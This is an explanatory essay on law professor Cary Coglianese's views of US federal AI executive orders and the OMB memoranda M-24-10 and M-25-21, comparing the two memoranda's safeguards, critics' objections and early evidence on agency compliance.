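# Cary Coglianese on US federal AI executive orders and OMB guidance for agencies

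## The federal orders and memoranda, and Coglianese's part in the debate

Cary Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania who studies regulation and how agencies make it. He directs the Penn Program on Regulation and advises The Regulatory Review, an online publication formerly named RegBlog. His author page there lists essays on private technical standards, Supreme Court precedent and climate policy, along with several on AI in government.

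Since 2023, Coglianese has written and spoken about how the White House governs AI, especially federal agencies' own use of it. He has also catalogued these uses. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, he mentioned chatbots that answer the public's questions, forecasts of who is breaking tax and regulatory rules, and tools that help manage the quality of agency adjudication. The White House steers agencies' use of AI mainly through executive orders and memoranda from its budget office, and most of his commentary concerns a handful of these documents.

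### What an order and a memorandum can do

An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless widely accept that the president has this power, as Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional authority or on authority that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, a president can set policy without waiting for Congress to legislate or for an agency to write a rule. A president cannot use an order to amend a statute or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

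Presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a policy that was reversed repeatedly over 17 years. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

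The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the government. Its director sends agencies memoranda that turn a law or an order into tasks specific enough for OMB to check. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call these "intermediate instruments". The same AI memorandum has to work for software that detects invasive bullfrogs and for a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide. (Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so this is partly an insider's account.)

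OMB's two AI memoranda bind agencies, but OMB wrote into both that they create no rights or obligations for the public. Someone who lost a benefit because of faulty agency software would therefore have to sue under some other law. Compliance with the memoranda depends largely on OMB and the agency's own officials.

Because OMB works for the president, a new administration can withdraw a memorandum about as easily as an executive order. But Congress told OMB in the AI in Government Act of 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and it repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Unless Congress changes those statutes, an administration can rewrite the guidance but can't do without it.

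### The sequence from 2020 to 2025

The sequence starts with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020, during his first term. He set nine principles for federal AI and told each agency to prepare a yearly AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it uses or plans to use AI. Agencies had to publish their inventories as far as the law and the protection of sensitive information allowed. If an agency found a tool that did not fit the order, it had 120 days after finishing its inventory to plan how to fix or retire the tool. Friedler and Selbst point out that neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded the order.

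President Biden signed a much broader order on October 30, 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, covered private developers and national security as well as agencies' own tools. OMB published a draft memorandum for public comment two days later, on November 1, so its staff had clearly started before Biden signed. The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is known as M-24-10. OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden had allowed.

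Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which gave OMB sixty days to revise the Biden administration's memorandum, M-24-10. That memorandum remained in effect until April 3, ten days past the deadline, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept much of the old one's structure. The later White House AI orders, of December 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, mainly concern state laws and AI companies.

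These documents do not all cover the same agencies. Trump's Executive Order 13960 and Biden's Executive Order 14110 both left out the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress placed at some distance from presidential control. Trump's order also left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB nevertheless included the independent regulatory agencies in M-24-10, because the two statutes behind the memorandum define "agency" broadly enough to include them, and it did the same in M-25-21. The statutory definition still excludes a few bodies, among them the Federal Election Commission and the Government Accountability Office. Coglianese was right to write in 2023 that Biden's order did not apply to independent agencies, but the final memorandum reached further than the order.

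### Section 10 of Executive Order 14110

Section 10 contains Biden's instructions on the government's own use of AI, and Coglianese expected it to interest administrative lawyers most. About half of it concerns staff. Within 45 days, White House offices had to identify where the government most needed AI specialists and convene a task force to speed up their hiring. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal human resources policy, had 60 days to review whether agencies needed authority to hire such people directly, 90 days to coordinate a pooled recruitment across agencies, and 120 days to issue guidance on pay incentives. Agency heads also had to offer AI training, which Biden wanted to reach managers, lawyers and procurement staff as well as technologists.

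The rest of the section concerns procedure. Biden instructed OMB's director to require a Chief AI Officer at each agency, an official with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting it and managing its risks. The two dozen large agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer would also set up AI governance boards of senior officials. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, OMB had to define minimum risk-management practices. Biden named several for it to include where appropriate:

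- public consultation
- checks on data quality
- assessment and mitigation of discrimination
- notice that an agency is using AI
- continuous monitoring
- human consideration and remedies for people who receive an adverse decision

In the order, Biden also discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and told them to limit access to particular services based on specific risk assessments. He left AI inside national security systems to a separate memorandum. Coglianese praised the pairing of skilled staff with required procedures.

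### What M-24-10 required of agencies

Every agency had 60 days, until May 27, 2024, to name its Chief AI Officer. By the same date, the large agencies had to convene their boards, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. Plans for complying with the memorandum were due after 180 days. The large agencies also had a year to publish an AI strategy, until March 28, 2025, six days before OMB replaced the memorandum.

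By December 1, 2024, an agency had to apply the minimum practices to every rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI tool, or stop using the tool until it complied. OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. Safety-impacting AI was AI whose output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

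OMB also listed purposes that it presumed to fall into these categories, such as controlling the safety functions of dams, predicting who will reoffend, and detecting benefit fraud. A Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption for a particular tool, but had to document a risk assessment first and report to OMB within 30 days.

Before using a tool in either category, an agency had to:

- Complete an AI impact assessment, a written review of the tool's purpose, expected benefits and risks. It had to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and document the quality of the data.
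- Test the tool for performance in its real-world context. An agency that could not see a vendor's code or data had to test some other way, for instance by querying the system and observing its outputs.
- Have an office or official with no direct part in developing the tool review the assessment and the test results.

If a tool was rights-impacting, the agency also had to check whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. The agency had to consult affected communities and, where appropriate, seek public feedback.

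Once a tool in either category was in use, the agency had to:

- Monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety.
- Conduct a human review, with fresh testing, at least once a year and after any significant modification.
- Mitigate new risks, and stop using the tool if they stayed above an acceptable level.
- Train the people operating it, including against automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence.
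- Identify decisions that the tool could not make without additional human oversight.
- Describe the tool in plain language in the public inventory, and give reasonable notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on it and were likely to feel its effects.

For rights-impacting tools, the agency also had to monitor for discrimination and notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from the AI, such as a denial of benefits. Where practicable, it had to let people contest these decisions before a human and opt out of the AI in favour of a human alternative. The opt-out did not apply to tools used solely against fraud, for cybersecurity or in criminal investigations.

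Nearly all of these duties require an agency to carry out a step. OMB set no maximum error rate and did not define the "acceptable level" of risk. It used softer language for the balance of benefits and risks, saying that an agency "should not" use a tool whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Friedler and Selbst attribute this to the limits of OMB's technology office, which could not supervise thousands of different uses and was unlikely to have the medical or engineering knowledge to judge them, so it asked for things it could verify and left the substantive judgments to the agencies. Coglianese calls rules of this type management-based regulation, in which an organisation must plan for, assess and monitor its own risks but does not have to adopt a fixed technical solution or reach a measured result.

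The memorandum also allowed for extensions, waivers and exemptions. Before October 15, 2024, an agency could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to one year for a particular use. A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for a specific tool after finding in writing that compliance would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency work. The memorandum did not cover national security systems or most research, and the intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department had to follow them but could report its uses in aggregate.

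The waiver power seems to be the weakest part of the design, because OMB gave it to the official whose job included advocating for AI inside the agency. That official could not delegate the decision, however, and had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a yearly summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, as far as law and government-wide policy allowed.

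### Coglianese's dated commentary

Coglianese's commentary begins with *People and Processes* (2023), written for the fall 2023 issue of an American Bar Association newsletter. The Regulatory Review republished the essay. He was responding to Executive Order 14110 and to OMB's draft guidance, months before OMB finalized it as M-24-10, and he expected the draft to change at least somewhat. A panel in July 2025 and an essay in March 2026 followed, both after OMB had issued M-25-21.

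## Why Coglianese supported the 2023 order

Coglianese supported Executive Order 14110 mainly because Biden had used a method that Coglianese had already recommended. In February 2023, eight months before the signing, he had argued in the *TechReg Chronicle* that regulators should make organisations manage the risks of their own algorithms, since no regulator could write detailed rules for all of them. He saw Section 10 of the order as the same idea applied to federal agencies.

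Coglianese's praise for the order was measured. Biden's deputy chief of staff had claimed that no government had ever taken stronger action on AI safety. In *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance*, the version of his essay that The Regulatory Review published, Coglianese called this technically right, but only because the European Union had not yet formally agreed to the terms of its AI Act. He thought the order would probably give the United States a significant framework for governing AI, but that Congress might still need to legislate.

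### Three kinds of rule

In the essay, Coglianese argued that AI takes many forms and serves many purposes, so the problems it causes vary too. Because of this variety and the speed at which the technology is changing, a detailed instruction that suits one tool will not suit the next. Setting a standard for results and leaving the method open is also difficult, because the results of AI are often hard to define or costly to monitor. Coglianese concluded that regulators should require managers to plan and assess throughout a tool's life, from design to deployment. He noted that agencies had already listed more than 700 nonmilitary uses of AI and that the number was climbing.

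Coglianese discussed the theory at greater length in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He compared three kinds of rules, which differ in what they require and in what the regulator has to know.

| Kind of rule | What the regulator requires | What the regulator must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A particular design, training method or use | Know the right design for every tool the rule covers | A ban on using race as a variable |
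| Performance-based | A result to reach or avoid, by any method | Define the result and measure it | A braking test for cars |
| Management-based | A system for finding, reducing and monitoring risks | Judge whether the organisation is managing its risks well | A food-safety plan or an AI impact assessment |

In Coglianese's view, prescriptive rules fail because AI systems vary in their design and performance as well as their uses. Meta, for example, uses some image classifiers to flag harmful content and similar ones to recommend posts. Developers also combine several algorithms in one system and replace them as better ones appear, and a model's performance can change when its data changes.

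Even a simple prohibition can misfire. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), considered a rule that forbids developers to use race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from something that correlates with race, such as a zip code, and a blunt ban may keep developers from finding and fixing the problem. (Colton Crum is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame.)

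Coglianese finds performance-based rules more appealing, but they require a regulator to state the result it wants in terms it can measure. Voluntary standards ask for algorithms that are fair, safe and explainable. He doubts that regulators can define these terms precisely, and asks how safe is safe enough. He allows for exceptions where AI is part of a larger system that a regulator can test. For example, he and Crum would still expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other car's brakes. Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that general-purpose models are harder to regulate this way because people can use them for so many tasks.

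This reasoning seems stronger against a single technical rule or test for all AI than against standards for particular uses, and many federal tools do one narrow job. For example, an agency that uses a model to flag doubtful benefit claims can measure how often the model is wrong, and someone could set a limit on that error rate, though OMB set none in M-24-10.

Some evidence suggests that management-based rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite research linking state laws that require pollution-prevention planning to lower toxic air emissions, and federal food-safety planning rules to fewer foodborne illnesses. In both cases, however, governments were regulating outside businesses, and researchers could count the harm. Those findings are weaker evidence for rules under which agencies supervise their own software, where the harm may be a wrongly denied claim that nobody notices.

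### Why hiring came first

Coglianese called the half of Section 10 on staffing "the bedrock of the entire executive order", and suspected that administrative lawyers would overlook it. He reasoned that standards adopted by a legislature or an agency will not work well without people who understand the technology and can implement and enforce them. Management-based rules probably need such people more than prescriptive ones do. An official can often use a checklist to check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but needs expertise to tell a thorough risk assessment from a superficial one.

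Coglianese expected agencies to buy many of their AI tools from contractors, but thought they would still need their own experts to write the contracts and make sure contractors fulfilled them. Someone would also have to keep testing and monitoring each tool after the purchase.

Coglianese had written about government contracts for AI with Lavi Ben Dor, then a law clerk at a federal appeals court, in The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022). They described a lawsuit by public school teachers in Texas whose district had used a private firm's algorithm to score their performance and relied partly on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The firm refused to disclose its method, citing trade secrets. The court accepted the firm's secrecy claim but found enough evidence for the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. It reasoned that the district's policy would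 not meet even minimum due process unless the district found another way for teachers to test the accuracy of their scores.

Coglianese and Ben Dor wanted governments to deal with this problem before signing a contract. The contract can require the vendor to waive some of its trade secret protection so the agency can check the algorithm for errors and bias. People affected by the algorithm could then learn at least what information it uses and what results it produces. An agency can also adjust the terms for each tool and revise them as the technology changes. Coglianese and Ben Dor hoped that large contractors would find it easier to follow the same practices for their private customers.

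They did not discuss who inside an agency would negotiate and enforce these terms, a gap that Coglianese's 2023 point about expertise fills. In M-24-10, OMB mostly gave recommendations on procurement. It said agencies should obtain documentation of a tool's limits, test contractors' claims in the setting where they planned to use the tool, and keep sufficient rights to their data. In September 2024, OMB issued a separate memorandum on buying AI that contained both requirements and guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *OMB Issues Additional Guidance to Federal Agencies on their Acquisition of AI* (2024).

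### The comparison with environmental reviews

Coglianese likened AI impact assessments to the reviews that agencies prepare under the National Environmental Policy Act, though he said the details would differ. Under that statute, an agency planning a major project such as a highway must study and document the likely environmental effects before it decides, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option. Coglianese expected AI assessments to help agencies catch many kinds of problems if agencies conducted them well.

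Coglianese did not mention that environmental reviews and AI assessments are enforced differently. People can sue over an inadequate environmental review, and a court can halt the project until the agency fixes it. OMB gave the public no comparable right in its memorandum. The pressure to write a careful AI assessment therefore had to come from inside the government.

Coglianese's description could also suggest that every federal AI tool would need an assessment, with a more rigorous one for tools that affect rights or safety. In the November 2023 draft he was discussing, OMB required assessments only for those two categories, so which tools needed one depended on how broadly OMB defined them.

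### Leashes, guardrails and the federal orders

Coglianese's basic view did not change when Trump revoked the order. Six weeks later, in *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese (2025) again treated the variety of AI tools, uses and harms as the fundamental difficulty. The fullest later version of the theory is his 2025 article with Crum in *Risk Analysis*.

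Coglianese and Crum object there to the common demand for AI "guardrails". A road guardrail is a fixed barrier that, once installed, protects people without further attention. The regulatory equivalents are bans, such as Italy's initial prohibition of ChatGPT, and fixed technical standards, such as the EU AI Act's provision on the statistical properties of training data. They prefer the image of a leash, which leaves a dog room to explore but protects others only while someone holds it.

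A firm would document what its AI tool is for, search for ways it could fail, adopt procedures to prevent those failures, and keep checking and correcting those procedures. A regulator could inspect the records or require an outside audit.

Coglianese and Crum apply this to a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. The software in a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the collision, but could not identify her or predict whether she would cross the car's path. The driver responsible for intervening was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more night-time testing. This is speculation, which they acknowledge with "perhaps", and the crash also shows how easily a person supervising the software can stop paying attention.

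They see a place for fixed rules where a risk is specific and the right response is clear. A regulator might, for example, require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. They would still want a broader management system to look for problems that nobody has yet specified.

In his 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese called the approach "hardly a panacea". He wrote that the evidence on its long-term effects is less clear, that organisations may lose their rigour over time, and that assessments can turn into rote paperwork. He and Crum repeat the warning about organisations that "go through the motions". They conclude that regulators or third parties will need to audit firms, and that auditors will need information about how an algorithm was built and operates.

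M-24-10 fell short of that standard. The independent review it required could come from another office in the same agency. Some commenters on the draft asked OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. In its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB said it had several ways to oversee agencies but would not commit in advance to withholding budget approval.

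In earlier writing about private firms, Selbst, who co-wrote the study of OMB's two memoranda, warned that impact assessments depend on good faith, which a company's incentives can easily undermine. Agencies don't have the same profit motive, but an agency with a large backlog may also badly want its tool to pass the assessment.

The 2025 article discusses the federal orders only briefly. Coglianese and Crum write that Executive Order 14110 never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms, but they still count it, along with the EU's AI Act, as evidence that governments were moving towards management-based rules.

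Two details in the passage need correcting. The passage quotes the order's words about training powerful models as an example of risk-management measures, but they come from a reporting requirement that Biden told the Commerce Department to impose on developers. It also quotes OMB's instruction to test tools "at least annually" as worded in the November 2023 draft. OMB kept the yearly review in the final memorandum but rewrote the paragraph.

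Neither slip damages their argument. But the article is not a study of the final M-24-10, and Coglianese does not appear to have published one. His 2025 book chapter with N. Shaikh covers a related topic, assessing and auditing AI in the public sector.

### Objections to the order's design

Nine days after Biden signed the order, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center published a sceptical commentary, *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said that the government was badly short of AI experts and that new PhDs would probably prefer private jobs at $800,000 a year. Without more experts, it argued, the government would struggle to tell who was complying, and enforcement could become arbitrary. Coglianese agreed that the government needed more experts and admitted that none of this would be easy. But he praised the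 order for its recruitment campaign, while the commentary questioned whether enough people would come. His essay did not discuss the pay gap.

The same commentary predicted a "regulatory crossfire" in which departments and independent agencies would claim authority over the same conduct. Coglianese thought an agency-centred approach made considerable sense because AI has so many uses. That is a reason to involve many agencies, but he did not say what should happen when two of them claim the same case. The problem mostly concerns the regulation of companies. OMB planned to coordinate agencies' work on their own tools through an interagency council. The Regulatory Review's *Biden's Artificial Intelligence Legacy*, a round-up of scholarship, later placed his "people and processes" label next to the criticisms about staffing and overlap, but included no reply from him.

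R Street, a free-market think tank, objected to the order the day the White House released it. In *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, it warned that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidance into back-door regulation of AI companies. It worried even more that the order would encourage the Federal Trade Commission to overreach. R Street welcomed the plan to admit more skilled immigrants, but wanted policy to focus on what AI systems do rather than how developers design them.

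Coglianese does not appear to have responded to R Street directly. His theory contains a partial answer, since he doubts that regulators can define and measure the outcomes R Street wanted them to focus on. His later remark that the order put no binding requirements directly on firms is a weaker answer because, as R Street pointed out, Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act to make some developers notify the government when training a model and share their safety test results. R Street also worried about what agencies would do next, but Trump revoked the order before that became clear.

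The two sides disagree on procurement. R Street saw a danger in using federal purchasing power to shape how private companies develop AI. Coglianese and Ben Dor had counted this influence as one advantage of their proposal, though they thought contract standards would be worthwhile even if the standards improved only the government's own tools.

The most detailed criticism came from people who liked the draft memorandum. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with agencies on data science, submitted a comment whose signers included a former US deputy chief technology officer and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The signers supported the Chief AI Officers, the hiring effort and real-world testing. They objected to "one-size-fits-all" minimum practices for government benefits and services. Coglianese uses the same phrase to criticize prescriptive rules.

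The signers worried that OMB's draft would count too many tools as rights-impacting. A tool qualified if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as access to government benefits. OMB had not defined benefits or services, so those terms could cover a campsite permit or the price of mailing a package. The draft could also cover software that only digitises documents or decides the order in which staff read cases. In an example they admitted was extreme, the signers noted that the Postal Service might have to let people opt out of machine reading of digits, which it began adopting in 1965.

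A Chief AI Officer could exempt a harmless tool, but the signers expected few officers to do so, because granting an exemption could expose an officer to scrutiny or sanctions. They also thought delay was harmful. The Internal Revenue Service was still entering digits from paper tax returns by hand and had a backlog of 10.2 million returns.

OMB received 208 comments and, in its reply, acknowledged complaints that the definitions could sweep in "innocuous use cases". RegLab had asked for the wording "the principal basis", but OMB settled on "a principal basis". OMB also let agencies use their existing appeal procedures to meet the new human review requirement, as RegLab had urged. It rejected the EU's approach of sorting tools into several levels of risk and called its own method more streamlined.

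RegLab had also wanted agencies to be allowed to use a tool with some bias if it was less biased than the process it replaced, and cited earlier work by Coglianese and Lai in support. In the final memorandum, OMB told agencies to stop using a tool for decisions if they could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, but did not add an explicit comparison with the existing process.

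Others thought the draft was too loose. Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, objected that agencies had too much leeway to waive the minimum practices. OMB responded by requiring yearly certification and a public summary of waivers. Coglianese did not discuss waivers in his essay.

Coglianese also does not appear to have answered RegLab's comment, but the 2025 article addresses a closely related subject. Coglianese and Crum propose that the regulator first ask whether a human doing the task would need risk regulation. If not, the regulator would then ask whether the AI adds a new risk and what the worst outcome could be. They would also compare the tool's mistakes with the mistakes people already make.

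Under this test, software that reads digits on envelopes would probably need no leash. The authors also want heavier requirements for more dangerous tools, much as a large dog needs a stronger leash. In M-24-10, however, OMB set one list of minimum practices for every tool in its two categories and a further list for all rights-impacting tools. Coglianese's own theory therefore gives RegLab's objection some support.

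## What changed under the Trump administration, and what Coglianese has said about it

Coglianese does not appear to have given a direct judgment on Trump's revocation of the 2023 order, on Executive Order 14179, on M-25-21, or on the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which promoted AI as a way to make government more responsive. He had praised the 2023 order for pairing skilled staff with required procedures. OMB kept most of those procedures in 2025, but the government lost some of its skilled staff.

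### The administration's reasons

In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that were holding back their use of AI. It wanted better public services and better value for taxpayers, and said risk policies should contain only the requirements needed for trustworthy use. But it said rapid innovation must not harm the public.

In January 2025, about ten weeks before OMB issued the new memorandum, R Street welcomed the revocation and Executive Order 14179. It considered Biden's policy fear-based and said Trump had "rightly hit the reset button". It wanted OMB to start again from a January 2020 memorandum that warned agencies against holding AI to an impossibly high standard.

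R Street also complained that the Biden administration had used OMB memoranda to make agency heads "micromanage AI developments" without a comprehensive statute behind them. The complaint does not fit M-24-10 well, because the memorandum excluded agencies' regulation of other people's AI, and Congress had twice told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' own use. The 2020 memorandum that R Street preferred was about regulating private AI, so it could not have replaced M-24-10.

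### What OMB kept and what it dropped

OMB left most of the internal machinery alone. The main losses are protections for individuals.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | One at every agency | Same |
| Governance board | Large agencies, meeting at least twice a year | Large agencies, with no minimum number of meetings |
| Use case inventory | Yearly and public | Same |
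| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data quality | Similar, plus a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Human review during use | At least yearly, with fresh testing | Periodic, where feasible |
| Notice to affected people | Required for AI-based services and, if rights-impacting, for adverse decisions | No requirement |
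| Human review of an appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out of the AI | Where practicable, for rights-impacting tools | Only for pilots, when possible |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and mitigate harmful disparities | Monitor for adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law |
| Waivers | Granted by the Chief AI Officer, reported to OMB and summarised publicly | Same |
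| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |

Some less visible edits could matter as much as the deletions. Both memoranda list purposes for which OMB presumes a tool needs safeguards. In 2024 the presumption applied if the tool controlled or significantly influenced the outcome, but in 2025 it applies only if the tool's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. The 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI already included that phrase, so OMB narrowed the presumption more than the definition.

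Agencies can also take a tool off the list more easily now. Previously, only the Chief AI Officer could make that decision, and had to report it to OMB. Under M-25-21, another suitable official can make it and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks. The Chief AI Officer can still overrule the decision, and the agency must still publish a summary of it.

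The list is shorter. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB removed election systems and a wide range of educational uses. OMB also removed tools that detect emotions or recommend who should have custody of a child. A tool for one of these purposes can still be high-impact, but the agency has to determine that from the general definition.

OMB also added an exemption for pilot programs. To qualify, a pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", which OMB did not define, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. The agency then needs to apply the minimum practices only where practicable. In M-24-10, OMB had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards.

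### A disability claim under both memoranda

Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads medical records and scores each disability claim from 0 to 100. An examiner sees the score before deciding, and most claims that score below 30 end in denial. (The tool is invented, but both memoranda list decisions about government benefits.)

Under M-24-10, OMB would presume the tool to be rights-impacting because the score significantly influences who gets benefits. The agency would write an impact assessment and test the tool on realistic claims, and an office that did not help develop it would review the results. The agency would also check whether the scores were less accurate for, say, older claimants, and consult the people affected. A claimant would learn that the agency used AI and, where practicable, could ask for a human to handle the claim without it. If the AI led to a denial, the agency would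 have to tell her so and explain any right to appeal.

Under M-25-21, the agency would first ask whether the score is a principal basis for the decision. It should conclude that it is if examiners follow the score as closely as in this example. OMB says a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency would then still need the assessment, testing and independent review, and would still have to train examiners and keep monitoring the tool. It would also have to estimate the tool's costs and savings, and a named official would sign to accept the risk.

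However, the agency would no longer have to compare the tool's accuracy across groups of claimants. It would have a looser duty to describe any data on legally protected groups and plan for foreseeable harms such as unlawful discrimination. It also would not have to tell the claimant about the score or offer her a way to avoid it, unless another law required this. She could still appeal, and the agency could handle the appeal through its ordinary process, but she might not know there was a score to challenge.

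If the agency instead ran the tool as a six-month pilot in two offices, even the testing and impact assessment would be required only where practicable. Claimants could still lose benefits during the pilot.

### Continuity or a new direction

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memoranda more notable than the changes. They attribute it partly to officials who had served in earlier administrations and partly to the work of drafting a memorandum and taking public comment. Their main explanation is that a government with thousands of AI uses needs such a document, whoever is president.

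Friedler and Selbst still see two important changes, a move away from individual rights, shown by the loss of notice and opt-outs, and a retreat from concern about bias. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words, so some cuts may be ordinary editing. But the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, which suggests to them that OMB meant to weaken the protections against discrimination.

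What remains refers mainly to discrimination that is already illegal, and the administration has taken a narrow view of what is illegal. In Executive Order 14281 (2025), Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory much more important for algorithms than the law on intentional discrimination.

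Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) also stresses continuity, and argues that agencies' investments in AI experts and oversight will keep their value. It describes public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, but OMB had already required this in M-24-10, which is further evidence of continuity.

In *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*, Frazier (2025) gives more weight to the policies' purpose. He argues in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Biden encouraged agencies to experiment with AI while following safeguards, whereas Trump made AI the default way to improve services. He calls this a shift from government with AI to "government by AI". He notes that OMB lists innovation first among its priorities and public trust last, and that it expects Chief AI Officers to promote adoption.

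Frazier thinks the safeguards will depend heavily on how often agencies waive them. This worry is reasonable, but it applied equally to M-24-10, which had almost the same waiver clause and also directed Chief AI Officers to advocate for AI. His argument about the administration's conduct is stronger than his argument about the memorandum's text. He points to the Department of Government Efficiency, which was reportedly using AI in sensitive settings with little oversight.

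The sharpest disagreement is over procurement. On the same day as M-25-21, OMB issued M-25-22, which replaced the September 2024 memorandum on buying AI. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, says in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (2025) that M-25-22 "all but erases" its predecessor. She describes the earlier policy as an attempt to use federal purchasing power to shape the whole market. If vendors had to assess risks, test their systems against attack and label synthetic content for their largest customer, these practices might become standard. She says that OMB dropped most of this, along with the requirement to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, but she credits OMB with stronger measures against dependence on a single vendor.

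Brookings disagrees, saying that M-25-22 continues most of the earlier procurement principles and adds a ban on vendors using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Friedler and Selbst also quote OMB's requirement that contracts ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Goodman's "all but erases" therefore seems too strong for the riskiest tools. It is more convincing for generative AI, where she found little beyond a promise of future "playbooks". In 2022, Coglianese and Ben Dor had also hoped that government contracts would influence the wider market.

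The case for continuity holds for agencies' internal duties but is weaker for claimants. In the disability example, the agency would do much of the same paperwork as before, but the claimant would lose two protections she could have used herself.

### Whether agencies followed the procedures

Continuity in written policy matters little if agencies don't follow it. The most systematic early evidence on whether they do comes from Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a study by Stanford RegLab and two partner institutions. They searched public records for 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, scored the agencies' compliance plans against 18 criteria, reviewed budget requests and interviewed Chief AI Officers.

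Large agencies mostly did what OMB had asked. Of the 35 largest, 33 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, and 30 (86 percent) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. By comparison, 12 percent of the agencies that had to publish AI plans under a 2019 order had done so. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 86 percent covers only large agencies. Across agencies of all sizes, counting each department together with its bureaus, the figure was 64 percent.

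The new officers often had limited time and money. Wang and colleagues found that 89 percent of them already held another job, such as chief information officer, and that only one came from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, the agencies that made such requests sought an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work.

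The study ended before the December 2024 deadline for safeguards, so it measures whether agencies set up oversight processes but not whether those processes made any tool safer. The 2024 inventories give a first indication of that, and they differ sharply by agency. Friedler and Selbst compared two departments with similar numbers of tools that affected rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but its evaluations of the rest were thorough. It disclosed that its suicide risk model was performing worse over time and that an update was under way. The Justice Department had 140 and took no extensions. It listed "None" as the key risks of every tool it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

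Coglianese had warned that assessments could become rote, and the Justice Department's answers look like an example. By contrast, the review of the veterans' suicide model recorded a real fault. The same memorandum required both assessments, so the difference probably lay in the departments' staff, leadership or attitude.

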